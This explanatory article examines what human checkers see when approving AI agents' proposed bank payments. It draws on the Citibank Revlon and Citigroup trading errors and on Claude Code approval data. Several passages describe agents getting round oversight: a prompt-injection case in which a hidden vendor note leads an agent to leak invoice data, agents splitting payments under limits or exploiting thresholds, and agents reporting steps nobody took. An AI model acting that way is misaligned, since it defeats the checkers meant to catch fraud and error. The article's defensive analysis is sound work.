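# What a human checker sees when approving an AI agent's proposed bank action

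## What the checker decides and what the approval packet contains

Maker-checker approval is a control that banks put on actions that could lose money or corrupt their records, such as payments, changes to a customer's credit limit and new rules for blocking suspected fraud. One person, the maker, prepares the action. A different person, the checker, examines it, and the bank carries it out only if the checker approves. Banks also call this dual approval or the four-eyes principle. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, uses the broader term "dual controls" in its guidance *Operational risk* (2026) for a process in which "two or more separate entities (usually persons)" act together to protect a sensitive function.

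Kayhan's *Why Dual Approval Matters* (2024), an article for Citi's business customers, lists four problems a checker can catch: a scam that has fooled the maker, a criminal who has logged in with the maker's password, a typing error in the account number or amount, and theft by an employee. To catch any of these, the checker must know or notice something that the maker missed or wants to hide. The check matters most when a payment cannot be reversed. Payments on Fedwire, the US Federal Reserve's large-value payment service, settle immediately and are final and irrevocable, according to the FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2024), a guide for American bank examiners.

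Older versions of the control required the checker to retype part of the transfer. American banks used to send Fedwire transfers through desktop software called FedLine. In the *FedLine Booklet* (2003) from the FFIEC, the joint council of US bank regulators, "verification" meant that a second operator retyped designated fields of the transfer. To retype an account number, an operator needs something to read it from, ideally the customer's original order. The recommended setting barred anyone who had entered or updated a transfer from verifying it. A looser setting barred only the last person to change it, so the original operator could verify the transfer after a colleague had altered it. The booklet also warned against giving an employee two user IDs, since one person could then enter a transfer under the first and verify it under the second.

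Kayhan writes that on Citi's platforms today, the approver verifies the request on a separate device, which may be a phone, and releases it. This is quicker, but the checker's knowledge of the transaction depends on what the screen shows. The approval packet is everything the checker sees about one proposed action.

### When the maker is an AI agent

An AI agent is software, usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal by calling tools, for example to read a mailbox, query a ledger or fill in a payment form. When an agent does the maker's job, the formal control stays the same and a person still approves or rejects the proposed action, but the checker's working conditions change a good deal.

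An agent can prepare proposals faster than a clerk can, so the number of proposals goes up. Too many approval prompts cause what *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" by reflex. The paper's remedy is to have rules block dangerous actions and let low-risk ones through, so that a person decides only the rest. Banks already do something similar when they send only payments above a certain value to a checker. However, Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte warn that a group of agents could learn to exploit approval thresholds without being instructed to, while each step still looked compliant.

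A language model also writes equally fluent text for good and bad payments, so the quality of the writing no longer helps the checker judge the quality of the work. A human maker in a hurry might type "new acct per email" in the comment field, and a careful checker would wonder why the note was so short.

A checker who doubts a human maker can ask, "Did you ring them? On which number?" An agent will answer such questions too, but its answer is more generated text and may describe a step that nobody took. Goss and colleagues give the case of one agent assuming that another had completed a step "that never actually happened". They recommend tool-use logs that nobody can alter afterwards. In this respect an agent may be the better maker to check, because a complete log of its calls is stronger evidence than a clerk's memory, provided that the checker sees the log or the part of it that bears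 on the decision.

Suppose a bank uses an agent to handle its suppliers' invoices, and the agent proposes paying EUR 184,500 to a supplier the bank has dealt with for years. The amount is plausible and the invoice looks ordinary, but somebody recently changed the account number on the supplier's record, so the money would go to a different account from last time.

If a supplier's bank details have changed, the supplier may have moved to another bank, or a criminal may have written in its name. Today's Conveyancer's *Redirected invoice scams down, but fraud remains ‘a national security threat’* explains that in this kind of fraud the payer means to pay a real creditor but pays a thief, who has often got into an email account and announced new bank details. It put British losses from these invoice and mandate scams at £41.3 million in 2025, the lowest since 2020. UK Finance (2026), the banking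 trade body behind the figures, credits the industry's spending on prevention. The FBI counted $3 billion of losses that year from business email compromise, a wider category. With an AI agent there is a third possibility, that the agent itself read an email about new bank details and updated the supplier's record before it proposed the payment. All of these cases look the same on a screen that shows only the payee's name, the amount and the due date.

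### The six parts of a packet

The checker could use the rest of the packet to tell them apart. It can contain six kinds of information, which differ more in who produced them than in how useful they look. The table defines each kind, using the supplier payment as the example. A "system of record" is a bank system whose entries count as official, here the ledger and the supplier master file.

| Part | What the checker sees | Who or what produces it | Could the agent have shaped it? |
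|---|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The instruction that the bank will execute, with its actual fields: EUR 184,500, payee, account number, date | The payment system, which reads the queued instruction | It chose the values. It cannot misdescribe them if the screen takes them from the queue and not from the agent's summary |
| Diff | The records before and after the action, side by side: invoice open, then paid; cash balance lower by EUR 184,500 | Software that compares the system of record with the proposed result | The "after" side follows from its proposal. The "before" side is safe only if the agent could not edit that record earlier |
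| Source evidence | The original documents and records: the invoice, the purchase order, the message about the new account | The supplier, the bank's purchasing staff, and whoever sent the message | Yes, by selection, if it picks what to attach; by editing, if it can write to the files |
| Risk flags | Warnings about one feature each, such as "account changed recently" | A rule or model that the bank's control staff run | Indirectly, through the data the rule reads, for example by splitting one invoice into two smaller payments |
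| Agent-written rationale | The agent's own text on why the payment is right: "The invoice matches the order and the supplier confirmed its new account" | The agent | Entirely |
| Independent data view | Data from a source the agent neither chose nor could edit, such as the receiving bank's answer on whose account it is | A service that queries that source without going through the agent | No. If it could, this would only be more source evidence |

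The right-hand column depends on how a bank builds its system. A box headed "payment details" might hold the queued instruction or the agent's description of it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a paper on approval screens for AI agents, insists on the queued instruction. It says a separate monitor should record the action, and the system should check again if any detail changes after the review. Without that second check, the bank can send a different payment from the one the person approved.

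Accurate fields are not enough for a checker to catch every breach. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. An attacker has hidden instructions in one vendor's note, which lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. The breach lies in how the agent made the file several steps earlier, so the checker cannot detect it from the request alone.

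The supplier payment has the same weakness, and here the diff can mislead. Software developers rely on diffs to review an agent's work, and according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code and Devin both present changes for approval as diffs. A diff suits a limit change well, since a move from 50,000 to 500,000 is hard to miss when the figures are side by side. But a diff of the payment shows only what the payment would change, such as an open invoice becoming a paid one. The account number would be identical on both sides because it changed earlier, in a separate action. Either the comparison must go back to the last payment the supplier is known to have received, or a risk flag must draw attention to the change. For a new fraud rule, a diff of the wording helps little, and the checker would learn more from a list of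 last month's payments that the rule would have stopped.

Missing source evidence can matter more than the evidence attached. If the agent attaches the invoice, the order and a polite letter about the new account, the file looks complete, and a checker may not notice that it contains no record of anyone calling the supplier on a number the bank already had. Hossain and colleagues ask for missing evidence to be marked explicitly. In the supplier case, the packet would include the line "no record of a call to the supplier", which a checker can act on and is less likely to miss than an empty space. Too much evidence can also be a problem. The Basel Committee remarks that too much data in management reports hampers decisions, as does too little, and a checker with two minutes to review forty attachments is in much the same position.

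The rationale is useful because, unlike the other parts of the packet, it can direct the checker to the one sentence in a long contract that justifies the amount. But its claims come from the agent under review. If the agent writes "The supplier confirmed its new account," the checker should look for the confirmation itself. If the packet doesn't contain it, the sentence reassures the checker without providing any evidence.

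A check can easily lose its independence by accident. Calling the supplier is an independent check if the phone number comes from a contract signed years ago, but if it comes from the email that announced the new account, the bank may well be calling the thief. Similarly, a supplier master file that the agent can edit can't verify the payment, even though it is the system of record. Supervisors have long asked for similar independence, and the FDIC's examiners look for reconciliation against independent information sources.

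### Two ways to be wrong

The checker can approve a wrong proposal or reject a correct one. In the supplier example, a wrong approval sends EUR 184,500 to a criminal. A wrong rejection leaves an honest supplier unpaid, may lead to a late fee and a complaint, and gives the bank's staff a reason to bypass the checker next time.

Hossain and colleagues measure the two with a pair of rates:

- Unsafe approval rate = wrong or forbidden proposals approved ÷ all wrong or forbidden proposals
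- Legitimate approval rate = correct proposals approved ÷ all correct proposals

A good screen lowers the first rate and keeps the second high. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker can make either one perfect without reading anything. The following example uses invented figures to compare four ways of handling 1,000 proposals, 10 of which are wrong.

| | Wrong proposals approved (of 10) | Correct proposals approved (of 990) | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Decisions that were right |
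|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Approve everything | 10 | 990 | 100% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Screen A | 3 | 940 | 30% | 95% | 94.7% |
| Screen B | 2 | 693 | 20% | 70% | 70.1% |

Rejecting everything gives an unsafe approval rate of zero, but it also stops the bank from paying anybody. A vendor could truthfully advertise Screen B by its unsafe approval rate alone, without mentioning that it held up 297 good payments, against 50 for Screen A. Whether B is worth using depends on what the errors cost, since it stops only one more wrong payment than A. If that payment is worth EUR 184,500 and the bank would recover none of it, B is worth using only if the 247 additional needless rejections cost less than about EUR 747 each. That may well be true for a supplier who can wait a day, but probably not for a house purchase due to complete at noon.

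The last column is misleading because nearly all the proposals are correct, so approving everything scores best. The imbalance is even greater in real payments. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026), fraud affects about 1 in 10,000 payment transactions. At that rate, a checker who approved every payment would be right 99.99% of the time, and one who examined 100 a day would see a fraudulent one about every hundred working days. An agent's own mistakes would add to the errors, but nobody has published a rate for those in banks. In any case, a long run of correct decisions is poor evidence that a checker is examining the proposals.

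Two terms describe how a checker's review can go wrong. Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) extends the term to handing AI decisions that a person should make. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it enough. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, describes it as "automatically relying or over-relying" on that output.

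Every unsafe approval of an agent's mistake is therefore a case of overreliance, whatever its cause. An attentive checker with a bad packet can make this error as easily as a bored one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls the opposite error, rejecting correct advice, under-reliance. It also notes that people who follow an accurate system in everything may get good results while merely complying with it. When the payment is good, a checker who compared the account number with an old contract and one who only clicked leave the same entry in the bank's log, so the difference between them shows only when a proposal is wrong.

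## Citibank's Revlon payment: a screen that did not show where the money would go

In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, about $7.8 million in interest. It sent the lenders roughly $900 million, after three people had reviewed the payment. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, collecting the company's payments and passing them on to the lenders. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal trial court in Manhattan set out the facts in a February 2021 opinion. *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022), the Second Circuit's ruling on appeal, repeats his account almost word for word.

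The payment was part of a swap in which five lenders, all with the same fund manager, were exchanging their shares of the 2016 loan for shares of a newer one. In such a swap, the borrower pays the interest that has built up so far, and the principal becomes part of the new loan without a cash payment. For administrative convenience, Revlon decided to pay interest to all the other lenders on the same day, and it sent Citibank the money to do so. Citibank should have paid out only the interest.

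### Three fields, one of them filled in

Citibank handled the loan in a program named Flexcube. The easiest, and perhaps only, way to carry out the swap was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, which triggered an interest payment to every lender. The employee then had to divert the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account", an internal account for bookkeeping entries that involve no cash. Staff could then rebuild the loan with the remaining lenders. Because the $894 million was an expected part of the transaction, the figure alone would not have alarmed anyone who knew the procedure.

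Most of Citibank's payments through Flexcube went to outside parties, so by default the program sent any payment out by wire. To override the default, an employee ticked boxes in a menu and typed an account number beside each one. Citibank's manual required the wash account in all three relevant fields.

| Field | What the manual required | What the maker entered |
|---|---|---|
| PRINCIPAL | Wash account | Wash account |
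| FRONT | Wash account | Nothing, so the default stayed in force |
| FUND | Wash account | Nothing, so the default stayed in force |

He filled in only the field with the obvious name, "PRINCIPAL". Furman's opinion reproduces the screen, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Citibank’s $900 Million Black Swan* describes it. The user directs "PRINCIPAL" to an internal ledger account and chooses to overwrite the default settlement instruction. The firm calls the two entries he left out "cryptic additions". The research company Forrester's *Why Citi’s $500M Mistake Is Really A Design Debt Interest Payment* notes the screen's many fields, unlabelled icons and lack of help text. Anyone who checked the screen to see where the principal would go would have found an internal account next to "PRINCIPAL".

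### What the three people saw and believed

Citibank required three people to review such a transaction and called this "six-eye" approval. The maker, Santhosh Kuppusamy Ravi, and the checker, Arokia Raj, worked for the Indian outsourcing company Wipro, in a team that served only Citibank. The final approver, Vincent Fratta, was a Citibank senior manager in Delaware.

Ravi built the transaction between 5:15 and 5:45 p.m., then emailed Raj that the principal was going to the wash account and the interest to the lenders. Raj reviewed the transaction, came to the same conclusion and passed it to Fratta with the note "Principal set to Wash and Interest Notice released to Investors." Fratta replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." All three believed that the PRINCIPAL field was enough by itself to send the principal to the wash account. Ravi's description of what they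 intended the payment to do had passed up the approval chain through Raj to Fratta, who agreed with it.

As Raj completed the last steps, Flexcube displayed a warning that the account was a wire account, with the words "Funds will be sent out of the bank. Do you want to continue?" The warning was accurate, but it gave no amount and did not distinguish interest from principal. Raj intended to send the interest out of the bank, so he clicked "YES".

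He would have seen the same warning if Ravi had filled in all three fields, because the interest had to go out in either case. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the problem plain:

odds of an error after the warning = odds before it × (chance of the warning if the payment is wrong ÷ chance of the warning if it is right)

The warning was certain to appear whether the entry was right or wrong, so it gave Raj no reason to think an error more likely. A warning that read "$902 million will leave the bank" would have signaled an error, because a correct entry could not have produced it.

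At 6:53 p.m., after the payment had gone out, Ravi sent Raj the supporting file, which contained the approval emails, the record of Revlon's money arriving and screenshots from Flexcube. Raj had earlier seen a warning that money would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount. The screenshots did, listing $7.8 million of interest and $894 million of principal under "Amount Paid". Ravi still saw nothing wrong, because he thought the $894 million had been paid into the wash account.

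### Why the reviews failed together

Fratta at first suspected a technical fault. According to Banking Dive, he said at the trial that he had come to accept that it was human error and that he was one of the people responsible. Forrester argues that when three experienced employees agree on what software will do and it does something else, the design has caused the error. Forrester publishes research on workplace software design, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its argument is good. The two explanations are compatible, because any of the three could have read the correct instruction in the manual, but nothing on the screen looked wrong enough to make them check it.

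More reviewers help when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose, with invented figures, that two reviewers each independently miss one error in ten. Together they miss one in a hundred. Now suppose that one error in twenty comes from a false belief that the maker and both reviewers share, so both reviewers miss every such error. Together they now miss about six in a hundred, and a third reviewer with the same belief would only reduce that to about five.

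The Revlon payment contained a shared error. Each review covered the input fields or an email summarising them, and a person can find a mistake in a field only by knowing what it should contain. If Ravi had mistyped the wash account's number, a second reader might well have noticed. None of the three reviews included a statement of what money would move as a result.

Raj saw such a statement at about 9:00 the next morning, when he opened an application that lists discrepancies between the previous day's credits and debits, as he normally did for work. He found surprisingly large ones and realised that the principal had gone to the lenders. His 9:37 email to Fratta began, "Principal was set to wash". He still believed that the fields were right, but he found the error because the comparison did not require him to understand Flexcube. Fratta warned his team that morning that the program was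 "not working properly", and learned the real cause later that day.

This is the most useful evidence in the case, since the same man missed the error in one view and found it in another. It is still one person on one occasion, and looking for discrepancies is a different task from approving a payment late in the day. But someone outside the bank found the error in much the same way, from two records that disagreed. Early that morning, a fund administrator wrote to HPS, an investment firm that managed part of the loan, surprised by a full repayment of principal when Citibank's notice listed only interest.

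Citibank began asking for the money back at about 2:25 p.m. Managers for about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten others, acting for 126 lenders, kept about $500 million. The loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so full repayment was a windfall. Furman ruled that these lenders could keep the money. In September 2022 the Second Circuit vacated his judgment and sent the case back. It held that the lenders had notice of the mistake and had no right to repayment yet, because the loan was not due for another three years.

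### A diff of the Revlon payment

A diff would have given the reviewers the morning's comparison on the evening before. For this payment it needs only three lines:

| | Expected | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Interest leaving the bank | $7.8 million | $7.8 million |
| **Principal leaving the bank** | **$0** | **about $894 million** |
| Total leaving the bank | $7.8 million | about $902 million |

The source of the figures in the two columns matters more than the layout. The "expected" figures should come from the order the team received before anyone opened Flexcube, which was to "pay the Principal to the Wash Account". If the maker fills in this column, it will contain the maker's misunderstanding. The "proposed" figures should come from a trial run, in which the software works out every ledger entry and wire without sending anything. A diff that took its figures from the input fields would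 have shown "principal to wash account", just as the emails did.

Revlon had sent money for the interest only, so the $894 million came out of Citibank's own funds. If the screen had compared the money received for this payment with the money about to go out, a reviewer would have seen the gap without relying on anyone's account of the plan or knowing what a wash account was.

The diff also needs totals. Citibank sent wires to 315 lenders, whose shares of the principal averaged about $2.8 million. In a list of several hundred lines, each amount might look like an ordinary loan payment. A long list is also a risk in itself, as was the pop-up with 711 warnings in Citigroup's 2022 trading error.

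### Diffs for other bank actions

The same method works for other actions, but a plain before-and-after view would often leave out the line that matters. The figures below are invented and follow the earlier supplier and credit limit examples.

| Record | Before | After | What the checker also needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | Paying account holds EUR 2,400,000 | EUR 2,215,500 | The total leaving the bank, next to the total on the invoice |
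| Payee record | Account ending 4471 | Account ending 9020 | Who or what made the change, when, and which account received the last payment |
| Credit limit | 50,000, of which the customer has drawn 41,000 | 500,000, with 41,000 drawn | The amount the customer can still draw, which rises from 9,000 to 459,000 |
| Ledger entries | None for this invoice | Supplier debt down by EUR 184,500, cash down by EUR 184,500 | Whether these are the accounts that such a payment normally touches |

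The software builds a diff like this by reading the current values from the system of record, running the queued instruction without committing it, and displaying how the values would change. When the checker approves, the software stores the result with the approval. It repeats this trial run just before execution, and if the result has changed, for instance because another payment has gone through, the action returns to the checker. A bank whose older systems have no trial mode would have to calculate the result in a separate copy of the posting rules. That copy can come to differ from the real rules, and the checker would then be approving an inaccurate forecast.

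This is straightforward for a credit limit, because one number changes and its effect can be found by subtraction. Payee records are harder, because the payment may come weeks after the account is changed. The checker should therefore see the last column of the payee row twice, when the record changes and when a payment first relies on it. Double-entry bookkeeping requires the two sides of a ledger entry to match, but they can match even when the amount is absurd or the account is wrong.

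A diff cannot show that a change was made for a false reason. If a thief's email prompted the change to the supplier's record, every field in the diff will still be accurate. The same is true if an agent raises a credit limit because of forged accounts. Citibank (2025) advises its business clients to have a process for adding or changing beneficiary details and to call back on a verified telephone number if a message seems suspicious. The call lets the client check the reason for the change.

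A diff of one action also doesn't show what several actions do together. Researchers have tried to fill this gap with statements of the actions' combined effects.

### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, made another large error in April 2024, and this time the amount was wrong. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, relied on an internal account and people familiar with the event. In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions violations had blocked four payments, totaling $280, to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. Citigroup soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system, so the technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand through a back-up screen that staff rarely used.

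The amount field on that screen was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not. The bank credited the customer with $81 trillion. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, and the entry went through at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank. In a statement, Citigroup described an input error "between two Citi ledger accounts" and said its controls would also have stopped any funds from leaving.

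Gandel and Franklin do not report what the second official was looking at, or how four small payments turned into a figure beginning with 81, which limits what anyone can conclude about the approval. If the second official's screen only confirmed that a colleague had re-entered the blocked payments, the packet was at fault and a diff of the balances would have supplied the missing information. But the official may have had the whole figure on screen and approved it. Recognising $81 trillion as wrong takes no knowledge of the software, so in that case better information would not necessarily have helped.

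In either case, the bank did not need to rely on a person here, because its system still held the original payments with their correct amounts. A rule could have compared the new entry with them and rejected it. A rule would have been harder to write for Revlon, because sending a lender its full principal is normal when a loan actually ends. The expected amount was in an instruction to the team, which someone had to read.

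In both cases, a comparison of balances revealed the error that the approvers had missed. The delay mattered much more in the Revlon case, because the lenders had Citibank's money overnight, while the $81 trillion never left Citigroup's own books.

Neither case provides an unsafe approval rate, because nobody has published how many errors the same reviewers stopped. Citigroup had 10 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before, according to an internal report that Gandel and Franklin cite. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no public figures for the industry. Former regulators and bank risk managers told Gandel and Franklin that near misses of this size were unusual among US banks.

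### If the maker had been an AI agent

Both makers were people, and part of what went wrong is specific to manual work. An agent that sends instructions directly to a payment system has no pre-filled zeros to delete, but some agents operate the bank's old screens by clicking and typing, and they would encounter the same field as the employee did.

The Revlon error applies more fully to AI agents. An agent with the manual might have done better than Ravi, because it could check all three field names every time without tiring. Without the manual, it would have had to guess from the labels, and a language model could make the same wrong guess about "PRINCIPAL" as a clerk. It would then have written a sentence much like Ravi's, and the approver, like Fratta, would have read a confident summary of what the maker intended.

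A bank might add a second AI agent to check the first. If both run on the same model and read the same documents, they are likely to share misunderstandings, like the three people at Citibank who all believed the same thing about one field. This is an inference from the Citibank case, which involved no AI. The same remedy would apply, which is to give the second reviewer, human or AI, the result of a trial run instead of the first agent's inputs.

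Ravi and the payments employee made honest mistakes, with no outsider trying to steer them, so their cases are not evidence about deception. An attacker who plants false instructions in an agent's mailbox can choose a payment that produces a clean diff, with the expected amount going to the account now on file.

An agent's speed makes the timing of the comparison more important. Ravi's misunderstanding affected one transaction before Raj found it the next morning. An agent that misreads a field will probably misread it in every similar payment, and it may prepare dozens overnight. Reconciliation the next day would find them all, but a bank that cannot recall those payments needs to make the comparison before it releases the first one.

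## Citigroup's 2022 trading error: 711 warnings in one pop-up

A comparison made before release usually reaches a person as a warning, which they can ignore. On 2 May 2022 a London trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, Citigroup's international broker-dealer, received 711 messages about one order, overrode every warning the software allowed anyone to override, and sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. Two British regulators fined the firm a combined £61.6 million in May 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. Their findings are in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

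### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader wanted to hedge part of a client's order by selling $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of stocks traded together. One tool for building baskets was unavailable that morning, so the trader typed the order straight into the order system, PTE. PTE had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for its size in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so PTE built a basket of 349 stocks worth roughly $444 billion.

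The trader checked the size in a field that normally multiplied the units by the index price. Because the price feed was down, PTE used −1 as the price, so the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended figure. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one. In effect, the trader checked the input against itself, much as Citibank's reviewers had passed Ravi's description of the Revlon payment from one to the next.

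### Warnings and blocks

PTE enforced its limits with hard blocks and soft blocks. A hard block stopped an order that crossed a limit, and the trader could not override it. A soft block only displayed a warning, and the trader could carry on.

At 8:56 a.m. a window headed "Trade Limit Warning" showed every limit the basket had crossed in a single list of 65 hard blocks and 646 soft ones. The window showed 18 lines at a time, and PTE did not require the trader to scroll through the other 693. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the first without reading to the end.

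One soft block did apply to the size of the whole basket. Its limit was $100 million, and the basket was more than 4,000 times that size. But its message was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount: "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found." (Wave notional is the total value of a basket.) Missing market data had disabled both the trader's own check and the warning meant to back it up.

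A second window, "Final Trade Confirmation", then showed that 291 orders remained in the basket, with a total value of about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK", and the orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's automated execution system.

| Control | Could the trader dismiss it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 646 soft warnings | Yes, all with one click | None |
| Hard blocks on any single stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares | No | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
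| Final confirmation of about $196 billion | Yes | None |
| CitiSmart's checks on arriving orders | No | Rejected 7 orders worth $7 billion |
| CitiSmart's automatic suspensions during trading | No, though another desk could release the orders | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |

That left nothing to stop 42 orders worth $24.6 billion. CitiSmart was selling in small slices over the day, so it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled at 9:10. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

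Only controls that the trader could not dismiss stopped any part of the order. These hard blocks applied to each stock, and none applied to the basket as a whole. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total size of a basket since 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by 2022. According to the FCA, the same block in London would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup added it eleven days after the error and cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

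A hard block suits amounts that no legitimate order would reach, but most errors are smaller than that. The trader meant to sell $58 million, so a basket ten times too large would be $580 million, well under a $4 billion limit. Somebody would still have to read a warning to catch that error. The notices describe no second person who had to approve the basket. The trader entered the order and was the only person reading the warnings, so the case is weaker evidence about a checker, who has not just typed the order and may be less sure it is correct.

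The trader found the mistake at 9:07 in a separate system that displayed the desk's overall risk. It should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead, it showed an $800 million bet on falling prices, and the figure was growing. Like Raj's discrepancy report, this system was useful because it did not depend on the field that contained the error.

A hard block has a further weakness when the maker is an AI agent, because agents look for another route after a refusal, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests. An agent whose EUR 184,500 payment exceeds a limit might propose two smaller ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a partial answer used in its coding agent, Claude Code. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the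 agent and calls in a person. A bank could do the same with an agent's blocked payments and show the checker the earlier attempts.

### Why most flags are false

In November 2020, a Citigroup trader on the same desk closed the pop-up and sent an order on, unaware that a software change had attached the wrong price limits to it. According to the PRA, the trader said the window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. That year Citigroup's internal auditors also found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, so the firm could not tell how often the warnings were right.

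Such habits are easy to understand from the arithmetic. Suppose a bank has 10,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong, and a risk flag that catches 90% of the wrong ones. It also fires on some of the correct ones, and that share is its false-alarm rate. The checker, looking at a flagged payment, wants to know how likely it is to be wrong:

share of flags that are right = wrong payments flagged ÷ (wrong payments flagged + correct payments flagged)

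| | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments flagged (of 20) | 18 | 18 |
| Correct payments flagged (of 9,980) | 499 | 50 |
| All flags | 517 | 68 |
| Share of flags that are right | 3.5% | 26.5% |
| Checker's time at five minutes a flag | 43 hours | 5.7 hours |

At the 5% false-alarm rate, a checker who dismisses every flag unread is right 499 times out of 517. Raising the catch rate hardly changes this, because correct payments far outnumber wrong ones. Even if the flag caught all 20 wrong payments, only 3.9% of flagged payments would be wrong. Reducing false alarms helps far more, although at the Irish fraud rate of 1 in 10,000, less than 2% of the payments flagged would be fraudulent even with the better flag.

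False alarms also add up across flags. If a bank runs ten flags, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and their false alarms are unrelated, about 4.9% of correct payments will trigger at least one. The checker's situation is then close to the one in the left-hand column, even though each team can truthfully report a low false-alarm rate for its own flag.

Fewer false alarms usually mean more missed errors. Anthropic published figures on this trade-off for the automatic checker that can approve Claude Code's actions in place of the user. The checker's first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second, slower stage rechecked whatever the first had blocked. Together they blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The miss rates are rough because they come from 52 real cases.

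On the 10,000 payments, the first stage alone would raise about 867 flags and miss one or two wrong payments. Both stages together would raise about 57 flags and miss three or four. One missed error on a large irrevocable payment may cost more than several hundred needless reviews, so a bank could reasonably use the first stage alone for its largest payments and both stages for the rest.

### What people do when an agent keeps asking

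The best records of people approving an AI agent's actions come from software development. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic has since made an automatic checker the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic does not explain whether it counted the same way both times, so the rise may not be real.

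A 97% approval rate alone doesn't show whether people have stopped reading. A perfect checker of the 10,000 payments would approve 9,980 of them, or 99.8%, and one who approved only 97% would be rejecting at least 280 good payments. Anthropic thinks that most prompts concern safe, routine commands. It notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code offers them, which suggests that they do read some things. But a plan is a draft, and a user may reject a safe one to get a better version.

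Anthropic also ran an experiment using commands that testers should have refused. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ran, even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 refused and 86.4% approved. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

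Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't state how the vendor chose when each tester would see a dangerous command. Fatigue cannot explain the low early rate, though. More than four in five testers approved a dangerous command when they had seen few prompts, so most of them either were not reading from the start or did not recognise the danger.

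Anthropic published the experiment to support its decision to let the automatic checker replace most prompts, so it had an interest in a poor human score. The testers had little to lose because the files were not their own, while a bank checker who approves a payment in their own name has more at stake. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the automatic checker blocked in the experiment, so the rate at which they approved legitimate commands is unknown. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and a large payment is closer to those than to a routine command.

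According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic's usage data show that new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. After roughly 750 sessions, the share is above 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift toward letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is sensible for code, which a developer can usually restore from an earlier version, but it works badly for wire transfers, because an interruption after settlement comes too late.

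Approval also seems to rise over longer periods among people who review an agent's finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compares the early and late approval rates of 400 people who each reviewed ten or more code changes from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months. It reports rising approval and declining scrutiny. Part of the rise could be justified, because the agents may have improved or reviewers may have learned which ones to trust.

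*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavier users hear of more incidents and face more prompts. The developers reported their own habits and may have made themselves sound more careful than they are.

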